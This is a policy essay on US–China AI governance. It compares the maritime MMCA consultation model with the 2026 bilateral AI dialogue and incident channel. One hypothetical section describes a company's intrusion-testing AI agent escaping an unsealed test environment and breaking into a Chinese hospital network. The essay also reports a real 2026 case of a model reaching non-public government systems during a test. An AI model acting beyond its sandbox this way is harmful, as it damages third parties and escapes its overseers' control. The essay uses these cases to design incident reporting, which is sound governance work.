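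A broader set of military proposals comes from the Track II dialogue, an unofficial exchange between experts, that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Several participants contributed to Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. One of them, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests that the two countries explore:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents
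- shared definitions of dangerous military actions involving AI
- an exchange of testing principles and documentation methods for military AI, without sharing code
- advance notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, followed by a report on safety lessons
- standard communication procedures for cases where an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects
- protection of official channels against AI-generated fakes
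- human authorization for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters, such as air intercepts and shadowing at sea
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control.

Some of these proposals would fit the MMCA well, though Kahl does not present them as additions to it. Communication procedures are already among the agreement's suggested topics, and its delegates could add a promise of human control to their reviews of encounters. The nuclear pledge and the protection of leaders' communications would need a more senior forum.

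The Chinese participants are interested in some of the same tools. Sun Chenghao proposes advance notice of AI deployments and reports after operations, and suggests contested maritime zones as one area for preventive work and joint exercises. Xiao Qian wants official channels to stay open in crises, but calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". American analysts saw a similar emphasis on trust in Beijing in the 1990s. Neither Sun nor Xiao cites the MMCA as a model.

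After the Shanghai meeting in November 2026, a Chinese military expert told Global Times that regular maritime dialogue could reduce miscalculation and that emergency procedures could stop incidents from escalating. The expert was discussing ships and aircraft, but many of the AI proposals are based on the same reasoning.

### Campbell's warning about Beijing

Kurt Campbell, deputy secretary of state under Biden, draws a much gloomier lesson from the military talks. In *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), he argues that China has resisted "establishing and codifying even basic rules of the road". He isn't writing about AI, but his argument would apply to any new channel that Beijing saw as serving American interests.

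Campbell thinks Chinese leaders see safety agreements as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" that lets American forces keep operating near China at less risk. They also worry that such agreements would lock in China's weaker position. The Communist Party wants to keep control over decisions in a crisis, so it does not welcome direct contact between officers.

Campbell's claim about rules is too strong, given that China signed the Rules of Behavior and still reviews them. At the November 2026 meeting, the two militaries also agreed on topics for 2027, as Global Times reported. He is more persuasive about crises, when China has often left American calls unanswered.

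Freeman and McFarland accept much of this criticism but still see value in the talks. They point out that Beijing usually returns to negotiations after a crisis and uses them to repair relations. Routine contacts can therefore be worth having even if nobody should count on them in an emergency. They also describe a crisis line that worked in autumn 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might attack before the US election and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reassured his counterpart over the defence telephone link.

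The 2020 call suggests that Beijing will talk when it fears immediate harm to itself. For AI talks, shared danger would then matter more than the exact format. Elmgren and Koh argue that if both governments think they benefit from an incident channel, neither has a reason to demand concessions for joining it. They see signs that the two governments' concerns are converging, including Xi's warnings about losing control of technology. But a government could fear AI accidents and still refuse to discuss one that embarrassed it.

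Freeman and McFarland also consider a text-based line, which might suit the Chinese system better. Chinese officials often cannot respond until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which may take days. A text-based line could let a junior official confirm receipt of a message without giving a substantive reply. This wouldn't make Beijing cooperate, but the sender would know that the warning had got through.

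### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, worries that talks could lead to formal limits on AI, which it opposes. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* supports regular communication, voluntary norms and crisis channels. The paper draws its evidence from arms control, not from the MMCA. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built warships without limits, while its former partners had planned their fleets around the treaty limits. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge weapons programme.

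R Street argues that cheating would be even harder to detect in AI, because inspectors would have nothing like a battleship's tonnage to measure. This is a serious objection to a treaty that limits AI development, but a much weaker one to an agreement about communication.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) applies this distinction to the US–China AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel that the governments agreed on in September 2026, and classes both as confidence-building measures. Neither would limit AI innovation or change the balance of AI power, and neither comes with enforcement or verification. A government that broke its promise to talk would deprive the other of information, but wouldn't gain the kind of advantage that Japan gained by building more warships.

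The MMCA supports her distinction. Both governments signed it, but it did not limit the size or equipment of either navy. The later Rules of Behavior show that talks can develop into rules, as R Street fears, but those rules cover conduct during encounters and do not restrict what either country builds. R Street's preferred example, the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, was also set up by a signed memorandum.

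Some of the Brookings and Carnegie proposals are close to R Street's position. In Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander object to treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI development. They also think it is too early for a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines on subjects such as cyber operations and military escalation. With a simple line for reporting incidents, the two sides could exchange warnings without first agreeing on what to forbid.

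In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls Carnegie's version of this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own safety decisions for its own reasons, while officials and unofficial experts exchanged information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan would share a technique even with a rival if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. Like Singer, he would keep chip controls out of the bargain.

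Sheehan wants such talks to show whether the other government's officials understand a risk and have put serious work into preventing it. He doesn't expect the talks to create trust in that government's intentions. American experts could learn a good deal by asking detailed questions about testing, even if they doubted their counterparts' promises. Sheehan accepts that such talks may not be enough as AI advances, and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

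## Would a consultation mechanism of this kind work for AI incidents?

An MMCA-style mechanism could work for reviewing AI incidents after they happen, as officers now review encounters at sea. It would help much less during an incident unless the two governments also promised to warn each other, which the MMCA doesn't require. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, but they have published very little about how it will work.

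### The official talks so far

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Biden administration sent technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led China's delegation. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, but the Chinese side objected to US technology restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

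In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not create a body to follow up on this statement of principle.

AI returned to the agenda in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit to launch intergovernmental talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks began in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng (Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The United States had already proposed a system for the two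 countries to notify each other of significant AI incidents, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

The two presidents approved a dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers both in three sentences. The two sides will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next exchange in November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is almost identical, but it uses the administration's preferred term, "Super Intelligence (SI)", and promises the next exchange "by" November.

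In a speech on 10 November, summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's summary listed none of these topics. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents to report, or what should happen after an alert.

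It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither report mentions a separate session of the dialogue or any progress on the channel. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month. The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the November exchange, but it would be a poor substitute for talks in which officials work out procedures.

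### How AI incidents differ from encounters at sea

| | Ships and aircraft | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Usually visible, and a known state | May be hard to trace, even to a country |
| Who is in control | Usually a crew under orders | Often a private company |
| Speed | Crews can often see an encounter developing | Damage can spread within minutes |
| Existing rules | Collision regulations and the Rules of Behavior | No comparable agreed rules |
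| What counts as an incident | A collision or near miss is easy to recognize | No agreed definition |

The biggest difference between military maritime incidents and AI incidents is what each side knows. When a Chinese fighter hit the American EP-3 in 2001, both governments soon knew which aircraft had collided, and argued about whose fault it was. After an AI incident, the government whose company built the system might be days ahead of the other in learning what happened, and might be the only one that can tell an accident from an attack. A prompt warning would therefore matter more for AI than it usually does at sea. The MMCA doesn't require either side to notify the other, which is a weakness for the two navies and would be a much larger one in an AI agreement.

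Private companies make warnings harder to guarantee. The MMCA already has trouble with vessels outside the two defence ministries' control, such as the civilian vessels that helped obstruct the Impeccable. Most of the important AI developers would also be outside their control. A government can't pass on a warning about an incident if the company responsible hasn't reported it.

The speed of AI incidents limits what talks between governments could do. Diplomats would not stop a software agent that moves through a network in ten minutes, but they could help the victim limit the damage and discourage a mistaken retaliation over the following days. A warning that arrives after a few hours could still be useful for discouraging retaliation.

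According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack. This is a good argument for meeting regularly before an emergency. Officials could review past cases and decide which should have led to a warning, much as MMCA delegates review encounters against the Rules of Behavior.

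Agreeing on rules of conduct would probably take longer. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a start. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri suggests the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. But Trump does not seem to want such requirements. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. A consultation agreement requires less of both leaders, since neither has to accept rules for his country's companies to start talking.

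### Does the difficulty of identifying military AI rule out talks?

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues that AI has a "double distinguishability" problem. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI because the same model can help a hospital or plan an air strike. A weapon that uses AI is also hard to tell from one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. Inspectors can count missiles, but they couldn't tell which of two identical-looking drones chooses its own targets.

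The difficulty of checking AI systems is a strong objection to limits that require verification. If the two countries agreed to cap the number of AI-controlled weapons, neither could easily check the other's compliance. A software update could also turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one after the inspectors had left.

Consultation can work despite this problem because, like the MMCA, it does not require counting anything. American and Chinese officials could discuss an AI failure without first agreeing on whether the system was military.

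The difficulty would still affect how much each side believed the other. Suppose Washington told Beijing that an intrusion into a Chinese network came from a company's failed test. Beijing would have no easy way to rule out a cyberattack by the US military, and a government caught attacking might well claim the intrusion was an accident.

Such a warning would be more credible if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion and if it included technical detail. An attacker usually wants to stay hidden, so a government that reports an intrusion early is probably not the attacker. With technical detail, the victim could compare the times, server addresses and stolen passwords in the warning with its own records. This would show whether the warning was accurate about what the system did, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

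### Who would talk to whom?

Each navy has an obvious counterpart in the other country. American and Chinese admirals do similar jobs, know the same rules of navigation and can ask a ship's captain for an explanation. Responsibility for AI, by contrast, is spread across many agencies in both governments. In Geneva, American technology officials met a Chinese delegation led by a specialist in relations with the United States, and each side had good reason to think it had sent the right people.

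The two governments have now chosen economic officials. Bessent and He are senior enough to reach their presidents, and they meet often; September's session was the eighth round of the trade consultations. Neither office is an obvious place to investigate a malfunctioning AI model, so they would need technical staff from other agencies.

Linking AI to trade also gives both governments a reason to keep meeting, because both want the trade talks. The talks survived at least some friction in November, when Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit and the presidents met anyway. But either side could hold up work on AI safety to get a better deal on tariffs or chips. AsiaOne reported that the future of the tariff truce would probably depend on another meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. If that meeting goes badly, the AI talks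 could suffer for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A hypothetical break-in at a hospital

In a hypothetical case, an American company is testing how well its new AI agent can break into computer networks. The company believes the test environment is sealed off, but a configuration error has left it connected to the internet. The agent breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu, copies staff passwords and knocks the appointment system offline. The hospital traces the intrusion to rented servers in Virginia within an hour. The company discovers its mistake eight hours later.

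AI models entered real outside systems during tests in 2026, including an OpenAI model that reached non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, as EconoTimes reported.

The MMCA would not require anyone to make a call. It binds the two countries' defence ministries, neither of which runs the company or the hospital. Even if both ministries agreed to treat the break-in as an MMCA matter, China would have to request a special meeting through diplomatic channels, and the Pentagon could refuse. The American delegates could choose how much to disclose, and the company would not have to tell them anything. After the 2001 collision, the special meeting took more than five months to arrange. If Beijing had already suspended the talks over Taiwan, the case would have to wait until they resumed. A later meeting could still be useful if American experts explained how the test had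 escaped and what would prevent a repeat.

Under AIRID, the dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose, the company could report to an American agency, which would notify a Chinese agency, which would contact the hospital. Cybersecurity specialists from the two countries could then compare evidence, and participants in the dialogue would review the case later. What the Americans had to disclose would depend on the categories and procedures the two governments had agreed on in advance.

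The weakest step would be the company's report to its own government. The company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing until it understood its liability, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not change that by itself. A suspension of the dialogue could also stop the notification procedure, unless the two governments had agreed to keep it running separately.

Washington would presumably warn Beijing through the AI incident channel, since Bessent spoke of each country reporting incidents that involve "its models". The published descriptions don't specify which officials would send and receive the warning, so the task might fall to Bessent's and He's staffs, although neither would know much about the intrusion. The descriptions also don't specify what a warning must contain, or whether the channel would stay open if either side suspended the dialogue.

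For the first eight hours after the trace, the hospital knows about the break-in and the American government doesn't. Washington can't send a warning yet, so the most useful message would be a question from Beijing asking whether an American AI system is responsible. American officials could then start contacting companies that test such agents. Without an answer, Chinese officials might spend those hours planning a response to what looked like an American attack on a hospital. Bessent described a channel for alerts and did not mention questions, but the Chinese foreign ministry's broader phrase, a channel "for AI incidents", would allow for them.

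### What the negotiators still have to decide

A reporting threshold based only on damage could miss this case. Elmgren and Koh's definition of an incident covers only events that need an urgent, large-scale response, so a broken appointment system at one hospital might not qualify, even though Beijing could easily mistake the cause for a hostile act. The threshold should probably also cover any break-in by an AI system that the other government could misread as an attack. Officials would then have to handle more reports of minor events, but they would also get regular practice using the channel.

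Each government needs a single office that answers at any hour. Its staff should understand computer intrusions, know which agency or company to contact next, and have permission to acknowledge a message before senior leaders decide how to respond. In the hospital case, a simple reply that American officials were investigating would help. Bessent and He could still supervise the arrangement and take over if an incident became a political crisis.

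Confidentiality would make it easier to admit a mistake. The two governments had to negotiate over the 2001 collision under worldwide scrutiny. A private technical message could give the hospital the information it needs before the two sides argue about an apology. Companies would also want confidentiality, since a full account of the break-in could expose trade secrets or show others how to repeat it. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details.

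Too much secrecy would also cause problems. If the agent used an unknown flaw in common hospital software, the software's maker and other hospitals would need to know quickly. The two governments could keep the exchange private but agree to release safety information, just as the MMCA allows them to publish an agreed summary.

Protection from political suspension will be the hardest part to put in writing. The governments could state that the channel stays open when the dialogue stops, give it separate staff and test it every week. These steps would not force anyone to answer, but they would remove some excuses for silence. A government that closed the channel would also risk missing a warning about its own hospitals. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, sees the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according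 to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel is hard to call durable yet, because both it and the dialogue depend heavily on a good relationship between the two presidents.

The governments seem to be keeping military matters at least partly separate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the AI channel among the presidents' agreements and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The separation makes sense because Beijing has often suspended military contacts first, and a dispute over a drone near Taiwan should not close an AI channel that hospitals depend on.

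But the two kinds of incident are hard to separate in the first few hours, because nobody may know yet whether a company or a military was behind an intrusion. The AI incident channel should therefore accept reports of any suspected AI incident, whatever its origin. Officials could pass the case to the defence ministries once they established that a military system was involved. Collisions between naval drones could go straight to the existing military channels, because the owner and location would usually be clear.

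The militaries could also clarify the scope of the Shenzhen agreement, which Bessent described in two ways. He first described human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that autonomously blocked a ship would break the broader version of the promise, but perhaps not the narrower one.
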